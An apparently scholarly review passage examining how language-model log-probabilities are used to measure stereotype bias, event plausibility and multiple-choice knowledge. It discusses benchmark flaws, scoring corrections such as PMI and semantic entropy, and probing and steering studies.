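Even a perfect scoring method works only if each pair of sentences isolates a stereotype, and many pairs don't. When Nangia and colleagues had new workers judge 100 examples from each collection, a majority accepted 80 from CrowS-Pairs and 62 from StereoSet. They also counted 23 CrowS-Pairs examples that express the same stereotype in both sentences, such as "Women are not hunters" and "Men are hunters". *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a wider audit by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues in 2021, showed that many benchmark items don't clearly express a stereotype, as Kumar (2026) notes in *Lost in Translation*.

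One example in Nangia and colleagues' paper pairs "People from the Middle East smell strongly of perfumes" with "People from the Canada smell strongly of perfume". The second sentence is ungrammatical. Scoring only the words the sentences share doesn't correct for this, because "the" is shared and is improbable before "Canada". A model could assign a higher probability to the stereotyping sentence because it has learned English grammar.

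StereoSet has a different difficulty with items such as "The chef made ___ food", where the stereotype is "delicious" and the anti-stereotype is "disgusting". Under the scoring rule, an ideal model would prefer neither word. Nadeem and colleagues concede that this could be a problem, since chefs usually do make good food.

The effect on the overall score depends on whether the faults favour one side. If a fifth of CrowS-Pairs were faulty and BERT chose at random on those pairs, its score of 60.5 would imply 63.1 on the sound ones. If the faults instead led BERT to choose the stereotyping sentence in every faulty pair, the same score would imply only 50.6. The second case is extreme, but it is consistent with the overall score.

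### Scores near 50%

Researchers commonly read a score of 50% as the absence of bias. *AfriStereo* (2025), for example, labels a ratio of 0.5 "unbiased". But the percentage records only which sentence in each pair is more probable, not by how much. A model that gives both sentences nearly equal probability in every pair can get the same score as one that gives them very different probabilities but rates the stereotypical sentence higher in only half the pairs. Nangia and colleagues therefore expected an unbiased model to show small differences within pairs as well as a score of 50.

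A poor language model can also score near 50. On StereoSet's test set, RoBERTa-base had an almost ideal stereotype score of 50.5, but it preferred the meaningful option to the meaningless one only 68.2% of the time, compared with 85.4% for BERT-base. A model choosing at random would score 50 on both measures. This matters for debiasing claims because a survey cited in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that improvements on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs could come with changes in language modelling ability.

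Small samples are another reason for caution. On all 1,508 pairs in CrowS-Pairs, an unbiased model would score within about 2.5 points of 50 in 95% of cases. Only 60 of those pairs are about disability, and for them the margin is nearly 13 points, so BERT's score of 61.7 on them isn't clear evidence of bias.

Kumar provides direct evidence of preferences cancelling out in ten open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. The test used 362 English items, mostly from StereoSet and a question-answering benchmark called BBQ, and machine translations into seven languages. If $\ell(s^+)$ and $\ell(s^-)$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped continuations, the score of an item is

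$$SS = \frac{e^{\ell(s^+)}}{e^{\ell(s^+)} + e^{\ell(s^-)}}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model rates both continuations equally. In English the average score was 0.536, and the models rated the stereotype higher on 63% of items. In Swahili the figures were 0.505 and 51%. The models still rated one continuation above the other, but it was not consistently the stereotype. The Swahili average therefore suggests almost no bias, even though individual items were typically no closer to 0.5 than in English. Their average distance from 0.5 was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in every other language except Hindi, where longer continuations reduced the difference.

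An item's English score also correlated only weakly with its translated score, at 0.23, or 0.27 when Kumar kept only the translations judged fully faithful. The models may hold different associations in different languages, or translation may change what an item expresses. Kumar's data can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither is a reason to think that a model with a lower average is fairer.

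Rewording the English items tested whether the results depend on a single wording. The average score typically moved by only 0.008, but a model chose the same continuation before and after rewording 65–74% of the time, compared with 50–53% expected by chance. Most of the rewordings came from translating items into another language and back, which can introduce other changes. Even so, the result for one wording is weak evidence about a particular stereotype, although an average over hundreds of items is fairly stable.

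Programming mistakes can also produce a neutral score. In StereoSet's public release, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotype, and it is easy to assume the reverse. When Kumar deliberately made this mistake and a similar one for BBQ, the English average fell to 0.49 and the differences between languages no longer looked reliable.

### Bias scores and biased behaviour

Developers care about stereotype scores mainly because the scores might predict how a model treats people in use. The best-known negative result, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020), concerns an older measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT compares word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, to see, for example, whether male words lie closer to career words than female words do. It therefore measures internal representations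 and doesn't involve sentence probability.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made word embeddings more or less biased, trained systems on them, and checked whether the systems' errors changed accordingly. The systems either worked out whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech. Their bias was measured as the gap in precision or recall between groups, such as women and men. On the pronoun task, bias in the embeddings had a moderate positive correlation with bias in the systems for word2vec embeddings, but no correlation for fastText embeddings. On hate speech detection, the correlations were absent, negative or confined to particular settings.

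Later work suggests that how closely the test matches the task explains part of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took an internal measure that had correlated strongly with biased behaviour when both came from the same dataset, and computed it on a different dataset. The correlation disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$).

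For current instruction-tuned models, it isn't even clear which behaviour a score should predict. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) measured stereotyping in seven tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 got these scores:

| Task | Stereotype score |
|---|---|
| Filling in a blank | 0.989 |
| Making a decision | 0.910 |
| Completing a sentence | 0.871 |
| Implicit association test | 0.483 |
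| Writing at length | 0.465 |
| Judging plausible answers | 0.156 |
| Continuing a context | 0.149 |

The unweighted average is 0.57, but hardly any of the tasks are close to it. Filling in a blank and continuing a context are probably the closest tasks to what StereoSet scores, and they gave opposite results, so no single likelihood score could predict both. Similarly, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on a finding that models with little bias on explicit questions showed systematic bias when asked to sort words between two groups.

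### Stereotypes inside the model

A stereotype score doesn't show where in the model a stereotype is encoded, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) points out about StereoSet. But measuring the model's vectors doesn't always give a better answer. Nadeem and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to extend WEAT from single words to words in sentences. The first compared the vectors that models computed for words in simple sentences such as "This is a man", and its results were inconclusive. The second used the model's output probability for an attribute given the group, and recovered the associations that WEAT had found in word embeddings. The vector comparison missed this pattern, probably because the similarity between two whole vectors is a crude measure of what they encode.

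Intervening on a model gives stronger evidence that it uses what it encodes about gender. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jesse Vig and colleagues that used causal mediation analysis, which traces an effect through a model by changing one internal component at a time. In text generation, the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, affected gender bias more than any other layer.

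## Probable, improbable and impossible events

The ideal model has no preference between the two sentences on a stereotype test, but it should have a clear one on a test of event knowledge, because some events are common, some are rare and some can't happen. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes four categories of event and illustrates them with ways of chilling a drink. Using ice is probable and using snow is improbable. Using fire is impossible because it would break a law of physics, though it might work in a story about magic. Using "yesterday" is inconceivable because yesterday isn't the kind of thing that could chill a drink in any world. Researchers call these modal categories because they concern what is possible.

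In a sentence about chilling a drink, a model can assign a higher probability to "ice" than to "fire" just because the phrase with "ice" is common. Assigning a higher probability to "snow" than to "fire" is better evidence that the model distinguishes possible events from impossible ones, because people rarely write about chilling drinks with either.

### Unlikely and impossible sentences

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova et al., 2022) compared sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", where swapping the nouns makes the event impossible. In other pairs, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the swap only makes the event unlikely. The sentences in each of these pairs contain the same words, so neither can score higher just because its words are more common. The study tested five models, from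 BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, and also used two other sets of pairs. The table shows how often people's average ratings and the models' probabilities favoured the plausible sentence.

| Plausible sentence | Implausible sentence | People (%) | Average of five models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop | The laptop bought the teacher | 100 | 96 |
| The actor won the award | The actor won the battle | 99 | 89 |
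| The cop is arresting the criminal | The criminal is arresting the cop | 100 | 85 |
| The nanny tutored the boy | The boy tutored the nanny | 95 | 78 |

A model can reject "The laptop bought the teacher" from a general pattern in text, since the subject of "bought" is nearly always a person or an organisation, but no such pattern rules out a boy who tutors. Some of the nanny pairs are also less clear-cut. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings of the two sentences differed by only 0.38 on average, compared with 0.78 for the laptop pairs. But the ratings differed by 0.76 for the cop pairs, and the models still averaged only 85%. That set has just 38 pairs, so it is weak evidence that models have trouble recognising unlikely events even when people do it easily.

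Sentence probability was a poor guide to plausibility when the sentences being compared were not a matched pair. A model's scores for the two sentences in a pair correlated at between 0.57 and 0.95, so the choice of words affected the score more than who did what to whom. People's ratings of the two sentences were not positively correlated.

Kauf and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' hidden states. In later layers, these probes separated the laptop pairs as well as probes trained on human ratings did, but they generally did worse than the ratings-based probes on the nanny pairs. Probes trained on impossible events transferred only partly to unlikely ones. The hidden states thus showed much the same gap as the probabilities.

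### When the impossible word fits the topic

In the laptop pairs, the alternative to the impossible event is a typical one, so a model can succeed by recognising what is typical. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, removed this help by also testing events that are possible but atypical. They varied whether the last word was related to the topic as well, as in these endings for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...":

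| Ending | Possible | Typical | Related to the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

The test had 154 pairs for each comparison in English and 57 in Mandarin. The base models chose the possible sentence less often when its last word was atypical or unrelated to the topic, and when the impossible sentence ended in a related word. In the hardest comparison, "guest" against "medication", no model did better than chance in either language.

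Michaelov and colleagues tested ten Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, throughout training. The models generally improved on the other comparisons, but none rose above chance on this one, and the larger models, if anything, got worse.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models may rely on typicality and relatedness instead of knowledge of the world. Their results are also compatible with a model that represents possibility. Suppose a model lowers the log-probability of an ending by 2 nats if it is impossible and raises it by 3 nats if it suits the topic. "Medication" then scores 1 nat higher than "guest", even though the model penalises impossibility. Such a model should do better when both endings suit the topic ("patient" against "medication") or neither does ("guest" against "stamp"), and the tested models did.

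In a regression on the English results, the frequency of both words strongly affected whether a model chose correctly, in addition to relatedness and typicality. The hardest pairs therefore violate the matching assumption, partly by design. On these pairs, topic and frequency can outweigh possibility in a model's predictions, so a wrong choice is poor evidence that the model does not represent possibility.

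### Physical impossibility

Hu and her co-authors got a more favourable result with 70 items like the chilled drink. They asked 149 people to sort the events into the four categories (the inconceivable category was called "nonsense") and another 50 to rate how likely each event was. They measured the average surprisal per token of each ending in three GPT-2 models and two Llama-3 models.

| Category | Example | People who chose this category (%) | Average likelihood rating (0 to 100) | Rise in surprisal from the row above, Llama-3-70B |
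|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96 | 92.2 | |
| Improbable | snow | 55 | 45.6 | 1.16 |
| Impossible | fire | 63 | 5.0 | 1.40 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83 | 4.2 | 1.30 |

The percentages, ratings and surprisals are for all 70 items. The last column comes from a regression that adjusts for how often each ending occurs in a large collection of text. Surprisal rose from each category to the next in all five models. An n-gram model built from 2.6 trillion tokens did not reliably separate the four categories, so counts of word sequences can't easily explain this pattern.

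People rated impossible and inconceivable events as almost equally unlikely, but the models assigned clearly lower probabilities to the inconceivable ones. String probability evidently reflects more than how likely people think an event is. The models' probabilities may differ because people write about impossible events in fiction but have little reason to write about inconceivable ones.

The adjustment for frequency may not have worked as intended. In all five models, endings that occur more often had higher surprisal, the reverse of the usual effect. This may be because of length, since a single word like "fire" occurs more often than a phrase like "a leaf" but has no predictable "a" to lower its average surprisal. If so, the frequency count partly measures length, and differences in the frequency of individual words could still affect the comparison.

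### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about the word "impossible". Kauf and Michaelov use it for sentences in which an object does something only a living being can do. Hu and her colleagues use it for events that break physical laws, such as baking a cake in a freezer. Neither Kauf nor Michaelov tested events of this second kind.

The choice of alternatives matters too. Kauf's impossible sentences are compared with typical ones, while Michaelov's hardest impossible sentences are compared with sentences that describe unusual but possible events and end in a word unrelated to the topic. Hu's items were not designed to set relatedness to the topic against possibility.

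Hu's improbable events are also mostly physical, whereas many of Kauf's are social. Hu and colleagues suggest that context can more easily make an unlikely social event normal. A boy might well tutor his nanny in a language he speaks better than she does, but there are few situations in which someone would chill a drink with snow. If they are right, the models' lower accuracy on the nanny pairs partly reflects a real difference in how easily context could make the events normal.

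Finally, Hu's main analysis compares average surprisals, while Kauf and Michaelov count how many pairs a model gets right. Two categories can differ clearly on average even when a fair number of individual pairs go the other way. But Hu's comparisons within items largely followed the same order, so this difference in method can explain only part of the disagreement.

### Log-probabilities after instruction tuning

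All of these experiments used models without instruction tuning. Tuning might make sentence probabilities a better guide to plausibility, because ordinary text overrepresents unusual events (people rarely report routine ones). *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested this with base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the plausible sentence had the higher log-probability, before and after tuning.

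| Pairs | Mistral | Falcon | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop (impossible) | 95 → 93 | 97 → 94 | 93 → 93 |
| Award (unlikely) | 91 → 93 | 92 → 91 | 93 → 93 |
| Nanny (unlikely) | 82 → 73 | 79 → 74 | 71 → 71 |

Tuning brought no general improvement. Only three of the nine changes were statistically significant: Mistral's drop on the nanny pairs, Falcon's drop on the laptop pairs and Mistral's small gain on the award pairs. Much of the overall drop came from active sentences like "The boy tutored the nanny", while performance on passive versions fell less.

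The title calls log-probabilities reliable, which is true mainly in comparison with asking the model. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with every prompt the researchers tried. The instruction-tuned Mistral was an exception. When shown both nanny sentences, it chose the more plausible one 84% of the time, compared with 73% by log-probability. It evidently still had the knowledge that its sentence probabilities now reflected less well. But with a different prompt it scored 50%, so answers to a single prompt aren't a safe replacement for log-probabilities. These are small models from 2023, and tuning may affect later ones differently.

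The location assumption fails in a second experiment from the same study. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd by itself but makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". "Beak" alone was more probable after this context than after an unhelpful one in 90–99% of cases, depending on the model, but the whole sentence was more probable in only 76–84%. After an unexpected "beak", the models adjusted quickly and sometimes gave the remaining words a higher probability than they did after the canary context, so the total for the sentence hid part of the difference at "beak".

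### A direction for each pair of categories

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the four categories in the hidden states of 11 models. They started from Hu's 70 items, written as sentences such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer." For each pair of categories, they ran the matched sentences through a model, took the hidden states of the final full stop and averaged the differences between partners. Because every sentence has a partner, this average is the difference-of-means direction. To classify a new pair, they compared the two sentences' scores along this direction, which requires no threshold. They chose a layer for each pair of categories by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the direction on four-fifths of the items and testing it on the rest.

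Lepori and colleagues then tested the directions on three other datasets. The first includes biological impossibilities, such as a person about to be born with two wings. The second is the source of Michaelov's English sentences, and the third consists of Kauf's pairs. Lepori and colleagues classify "The laptop bought the teacher" as inconceivable, so their "inconceivable" corresponds to "impossible" in the two earlier studies. Hu's inconceivable items put an abstract noun where the sentence needs an object ("inside a sigh"), while those in the test sets make an object act like a living being, so a direction that detected only abstract nouns should not transfer to the test sets.

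The researchers compared their directions with three other ways of classifying the same pairs:

- The summed log-probability of each sentence, with the more probable sentence assigned to the more ordinary category.
- Principal components, which are the directions along which hidden states vary most. They computed the first three from ordinary Wikipedia sentences and used Hu's items to choose among them.
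- Random directions, chosen in the same way.

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the fitted directions matched or outperformed sentence probability on every pair of categories in the test sets, sometimes by a wide margin. They also did better overall than the principal components and random directions. Sentence probability also did well on Kauf's swapped sentences. But on pairs such as "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" and the same sentence with "microscope" in place of "traveler", it was systematically higher for the impossible sentence, while the fitted directions classified the pairs reliably.

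The six smaller models gave mixed results. Sentence probability separated probable from inconceivable events better than the fitted directions did, which suggests that these models have no single direction that covers both abstract nouns and acting objects. Four of the six belong to the old GPT-2 family, so the difference may be due to training as well as size.

Only one of the three datasets, the one with biological impossibilities, can be used to test the direction separating improbable from impossible events, the distinction that matters most here. None contains both impossible and inconceivable events, so the researchers could test the direction separating those two categories only on held-out items from Hu's dataset.

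### Fitted directions and unfitted scores

Lepori and colleagues fitted each direction to labelled examples and chose its layer, but used sentence probability without any fitting. This comparison is fair if the question is whether hidden states distinguish the categories, because a probe always needs labelled examples. Testing on other datasets makes it less likely that the directions only reflect quirks of Hu's items.

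The comparison is a less fair test of whether the output lacks the information. A researcher could also fit a classifier to the output, for example by training a regression on the surprisal of the last word, its frequency and its relatedness to the topic, using the same 70 items. The regression could adjust for frequency and topic, whose effects remain in an unadjusted log-probability. If it classified the new pairs as well as the fitted directions did, the earlier failure would have come from the scoring method.

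On the traveler and microscope pairs, the principal components did about as well as the fitted directions, although the researchers had computed them without any information about possibility. This raises another doubt, because the possible ending in these pairs is a living being and the impossible one is an object. A direction that separated living beings from objects would get the pairs right without representing whether the event could happen. Kauf's laptop pairs guard against this when probable events are compared with inconceivable ones, because "The laptop bought the teacher" ends with the person, but not when improbable events are compared with inconceivable ones. Researchers could test for the problem by giving the model only the last word and a full stop, and checking whether the direction still separates the pairs.

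The two measures also differ in timing. A left-to-right model assigns a probability to "microscope" before reading that word, so the sentence's probability measures how strongly the model expected the sentence. The direction is measured in the hidden state at the final full stop, after the model has read the whole sentence. That hidden state can affect only the probabilities of later text, which isn't part of the sentence's score. So the readout assumption can't hold for this comparison, whatever the model has learned. A closer comparison would score a continuation, such as "That is impossible" against "That is unusual", though the uneven results from prompting suggest that the continuation's wording would matter.

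### Human judgments and steering

In one experiment, Lepori and colleagues remove part of the imbalance by fitting both methods to human answers. They scored each sentence along three directions (probable against improbable, improbable against impossible, and impossible against inconceivable). They then trained one logistic regression on these scores and another on summed log-probability to predict what share of people would choose each category. For each sentence, they made the predictions after fitting the regressions to all the other sentences. The table compares the percentage of people who called an event possible with the predictions based on Gemma-2-9B.

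| Event | People (%) | Predicted from three directions (%) | Predicted from log-probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100 | 99 | 70 |
| Cleaning a road | 97 | 94 | 62 |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100 | 94 | 59 |
| Staying awake for five days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
| Staying awake for five years | 5 | 25 | 60 |

Predictions based on log-probability hardly change between cleaning a car and cleaning a cloud, while those based on the directions follow people's answers, including their disagreement about staying awake for five days. The authors selected these examples, but the directions also predicted human answers better than log-probability did across the three datasets. The directions provided three inputs and log-probability only one, which could give the directions an advantage. But three principal components or three random directions did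 worse than these directions, so the number of inputs can't be the whole explanation.

To test whether the directions affect the output, Lepori and colleagues multiplied each one by five and added it to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, at every token position in the chosen layer, while the models completed 30 sentence openings. Without intervention, Gemma completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". Steering towards impossible events produced "new song" and "snake", and steering towards inconceivable ones produced "smile". The method didn't always work. When steered towards inconceivable events, Llama still completed "Someone hit the ball with a" with "bat" and "club".

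Completions generated without steering had the lowest surprisal under the original model. Surprisal was higher with the improbable vector, higher still with the impossible vector, and highest with the inconceivable vector. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary. They compared steering only with no intervention, and adding any large vector can make a model's text less predictable. Even the order could reflect the lengths of the three vectors, because multiplying a longer vector by five disturbs the hidden state more. Adding random vectors of the same lengths would test both possibilities.

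## One answer with several wordings

Researchers often test what a model knows by giving it a question with a few possible answers and treating the most probable answer as the model's choice. This assumes that each answer has only one wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed how the method can fail when an answer's probability is split among different wordings.

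Suppose a benchmark question is "Which device do people use to write a program?" and the listed answers are "computer" and "radio". A model gives "computer" a probability of 0.25, "PC" 0.20 and "radio" 0.30. Its highest-probability listed answer is "radio", although the two names for the right answer have a total probability of 0.45. Listing "PC" instead of "computer" would not change the result. Holtzman and colleagues describe a similar case in GPT-3. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, it gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

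### Dividing by the prior probability

Holtzman and colleagues propose scoring an answer by how much the question raises its probability. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $x_{\text{domain}}$ a short neutral string such as "the answer is:", the score is

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\mathrm{DC}}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

They call this domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. The denominator is the answer's prior probability, which is how probable the string is as an answer before the model has seen the question. Dividing by it removes the advantage that a common string has after any question, much as SLOR corrects for word frequency. With invented priors, the example becomes:

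| Answer | Probability after the question | Prior probability | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| computer | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 | 1.61 |
| PC | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5 | 1.61 |
| radio | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 1.10 |

Both names for the right answer now beat "radio". To see why, split the probability of a string into the probability of its meaning $m$ and the share of that probability that goes to this wording:

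$$P(y \mid x) = P(m \mid x)\, P(y \mid m, x)$$

"Computer" has five-ninths of the probability of its meaning both before and after the question, so the share cancels in the ratio. But the division also removes the prior probability of the meaning. The score is therefore highest for the meaning whose probability rose by the largest factor after the question, which may not be the most probable meaning. If the prior of "radio" were 0.05, its ratio would be 6 and it would again score highest, even though the model gives the right meaning 0.45. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection and notes that the score penalises answers that suit many questions.

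Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 13 datasets, some in more than one version, with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It gave the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the dataset versions, depending on the model. These are the percentages of correct answers for the largest GPT-3 on five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Raw probability | Average log-probability per token | Corrected score |
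|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

HellaSwag's wrong answers are often strange in themselves, so their low prior probability is a useful clue, and the correction discards it.

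These gains don't show that competition was the problem, because the correction also removes differences in how common the answers are. Holtzman and colleagues therefore used COPA to eliminate competition directly. One of its questions begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". They reversed it, so that GPT-3 scored the same string, "the bar closed", after either "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so". Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but in the reversed version the log-probability of "the bar closed" stayed at about −12.

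*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) illustrates the same reversal with the question "Who barks?" and invented probabilities of 0.3 for "dog", 0.3 for "puppy" and 0.4 for "cat". "Cat" is more probable than "dog" given the question, but the question is more probable given "dog" (0.9) than given "cat" (0.4).

The COPA results only weakly support Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that competition is the main reason raw probability does worse than their corrected score. Averaged over the eight models, raw probability was right on 71.9% of the original questions and 72.7% of the reversed ones, while the corrected score was right on 74.8% of the originals. Eliminating competition by reversing the questions recovered only about a quarter of the gain, and the largest GPT-3 did slightly worse on the reversed questions. The reversed sentences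 are less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

### When competition can't change the choice

Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when competition can be ruled out. Let $L$ be the set of listed answers, $\hat{y}$ the most probable of them and $y_2$ the second. Competition can't affect the choice if

$$1 - \sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell \mid x) < P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)$$

The left side is the probability of all unlisted strings, and the right side is the gap between the top two answers. In the paper's example, the question is what someone should use to submerge themselves in water, and a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for unlisted strings. Even if all of those strings meant "puddle", its total would be 0.45, still below the 0.55 for "whirlpool bath".

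The computer example fails the condition because the unlisted strings (including "PC") have a total probability of 0.45, which is larger than the 0.05 gap between "radio" and "computer". This failure shows only that competition between wordings could have changed the choice. If the unlisted strings were all irrelevant, such as "I don't know", adding up the probabilities of each answer's wordings would not change the choice.

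Listing the possible answers in the prompt moves probability onto them. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared prompts that left out the possible answers with prompts that listed them under letters. For the lettered prompts, they scored the letters. The table shows their results on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, with one solved example in each prompt. Each cell gives the percentage without the listed answers, then the percentage with them.

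| Model | Condition holds (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 0.9 → 78.3 | 33.9 → 27.3 |
| GPT-3 curie | 1.4 → 78.8 | 34.2 → 26.4 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 2.8 → 88.2 | 38.5 → 41.2 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 1.1 → 98.3 | 34.2 → 54.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.8 → 100 | 47.5 → 65.3 |

In all five models, the total probability of the scored answers rose from below 5% to about 98% or more. But accuracy fell almost to chance in the first two, which had no instruction tuning. On CommonsenseQA, OPT's accuracy dropped from 57.4% to 18.4%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. OPT evidently still had the knowledge it showed on the first prompt, but the lettered format also requires a model to match its choice to a label, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains.

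Concentrating probability on the listed answers needn't improve accuracy, because a model can learn from the list which strings are acceptable without learning which is right. In another experiment, Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the MMLU answers without the question, and the models still gave them 67% of the probability on average. Adding the question raised this by only about 3 points but improved accuracy by about 12.

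The correction for prior probability nearly always helped when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt listed lettered answers, it lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy on MMLU from 65.3% to 52.9%. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend using the correction, and prompts that don't list the answers, for models without instruction tuning. For instruction-tuned models, they recommend lettered answers and no correction.

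### Adding up the wordings

The most direct remedy is to score meanings instead of strings. A semantic equivalence class $c$ is the set of all strings that express one meaning in a given context, and its probability is the sum of theirs:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

In the computer example, the right answer's class has at least 0.45 and wins. In practice, nobody can list every member of a class. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, get around this by having the model generate several answers to a question, grouping those that mean the same, and adding up the probabilities within each group. They then calculate the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the model's probability is spread over different meanings:

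$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these three answers is 0.94. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. Most of the original entropy therefore came from variation in wording rather than uncertainty about which city is the capital.

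Kuhn and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy predicts mistakes in OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA questions, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.83, better than the entropy of the individual strings. Ten generated answers had 1.89 different meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. But semantic entropy measures only how consistent a model is, so it is also low when a model confidently gives the same false answer in many wordings.

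Grouping answers requires a rule for when two of them mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues group two answers if each entails the other, which they test with a smaller model trained to recognise entailment. They give this model the question along with each answer, because "Paris" by itself doesn't state that Paris is the capital of France. The model's results matched their own labels in 92.7% of cases in TriviaQA and 95.5% in CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) uses the same two-way test.

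Several standard examples of competing wordings would fail this test if it were applied strictly. A dog need not be a puppy, a bathtub need not be a whirlpool bath, and "it was 3:30 AM" doesn't entail "it was 3 AM", though either time would explain why a bar closed. A looser standard would group these answers, but it could also group answers that the question is meant to distinguish. The probability of a meaning therefore depends on the researcher's standard of sameness as well as on the model.

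### Paraphrased answers in recent tests

Some researchers still deal with competition between wordings mainly by controlling the format. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) keeps formatting consistent and tries several response formats. This can help with variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS", but synonyms still compete.

In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answers' wording still matters. They trained a billion-parameter model on English text and another on the same text after machine translation into Spanish and back. The two training sets should contain nearly the same facts in different words, although translation may lose some information. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote up to five paraphrases of every answer, right or wrong, and each answer received the score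 of its most probable wording. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Original text | Back-translated text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, one wording | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| ARC-Easy, best of several wordings | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| HellaSwag, one wording | 44.5 | 40.1 |
| HellaSwag, best of several wordings | 41.5 | 42.7 |

The differences under standard scoring seem to come largely from how well the benchmark's wording matched each model's training text. In a similar comparison of English and Spanish models on ARC-Easy, correcting for prior probability reduced the gap only from 5.3 to 4.4 points.

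Overall accuracy understates the effect of paraphrasing because gains and losses partly cancel. On ARC-Easy, paraphrasing changed the English model's answer from wrong to right on 102 questions and from right to wrong on 149, together about a tenth of the test. In one question, "parasite-host" had a log-probability of −4.2 and lost to "mutualism" at −3.6, but its paraphrase "parasitism" scored −0.5. In another, the model chose the correct "Genes control inherited traits in organisms", but switched to a wrong answer when "Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations" was reworded as "Genes can skip generations". A model's choice under a single wording is therefore weak evidence of whether it knows a particular fact.

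Janeiro and colleagues also paraphrased only the correct answers, which raised accuracy much more, and took this as evidence of hidden knowledge. On MMLU, the smallest English model went from 33.3% to 62.5%. But paraphrasing every answer is the fairer test, because giving the correct answer six chances and the other three only one each would raise accuracy even if the scores carried no information about which answer was correct. If all nine scores were independent random draws from the same distribution, the correct answer would have the best score two-thirds of the time.

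Taking the best wording differs from adding up the wordings. In the computer example, the best wording of the right answer has a probability of 0.25, which is still below the 0.30 for "radio". The two methods gave similar results for the English model on ARC-Easy, 70.5% and 71.2% (averaged over three training runs), probably because one wording usually has most of the probability. Averaging the log-probabilities of the wordings did worse, at 67.2%, since a single awkward paraphrase can lower the score of a good answer.

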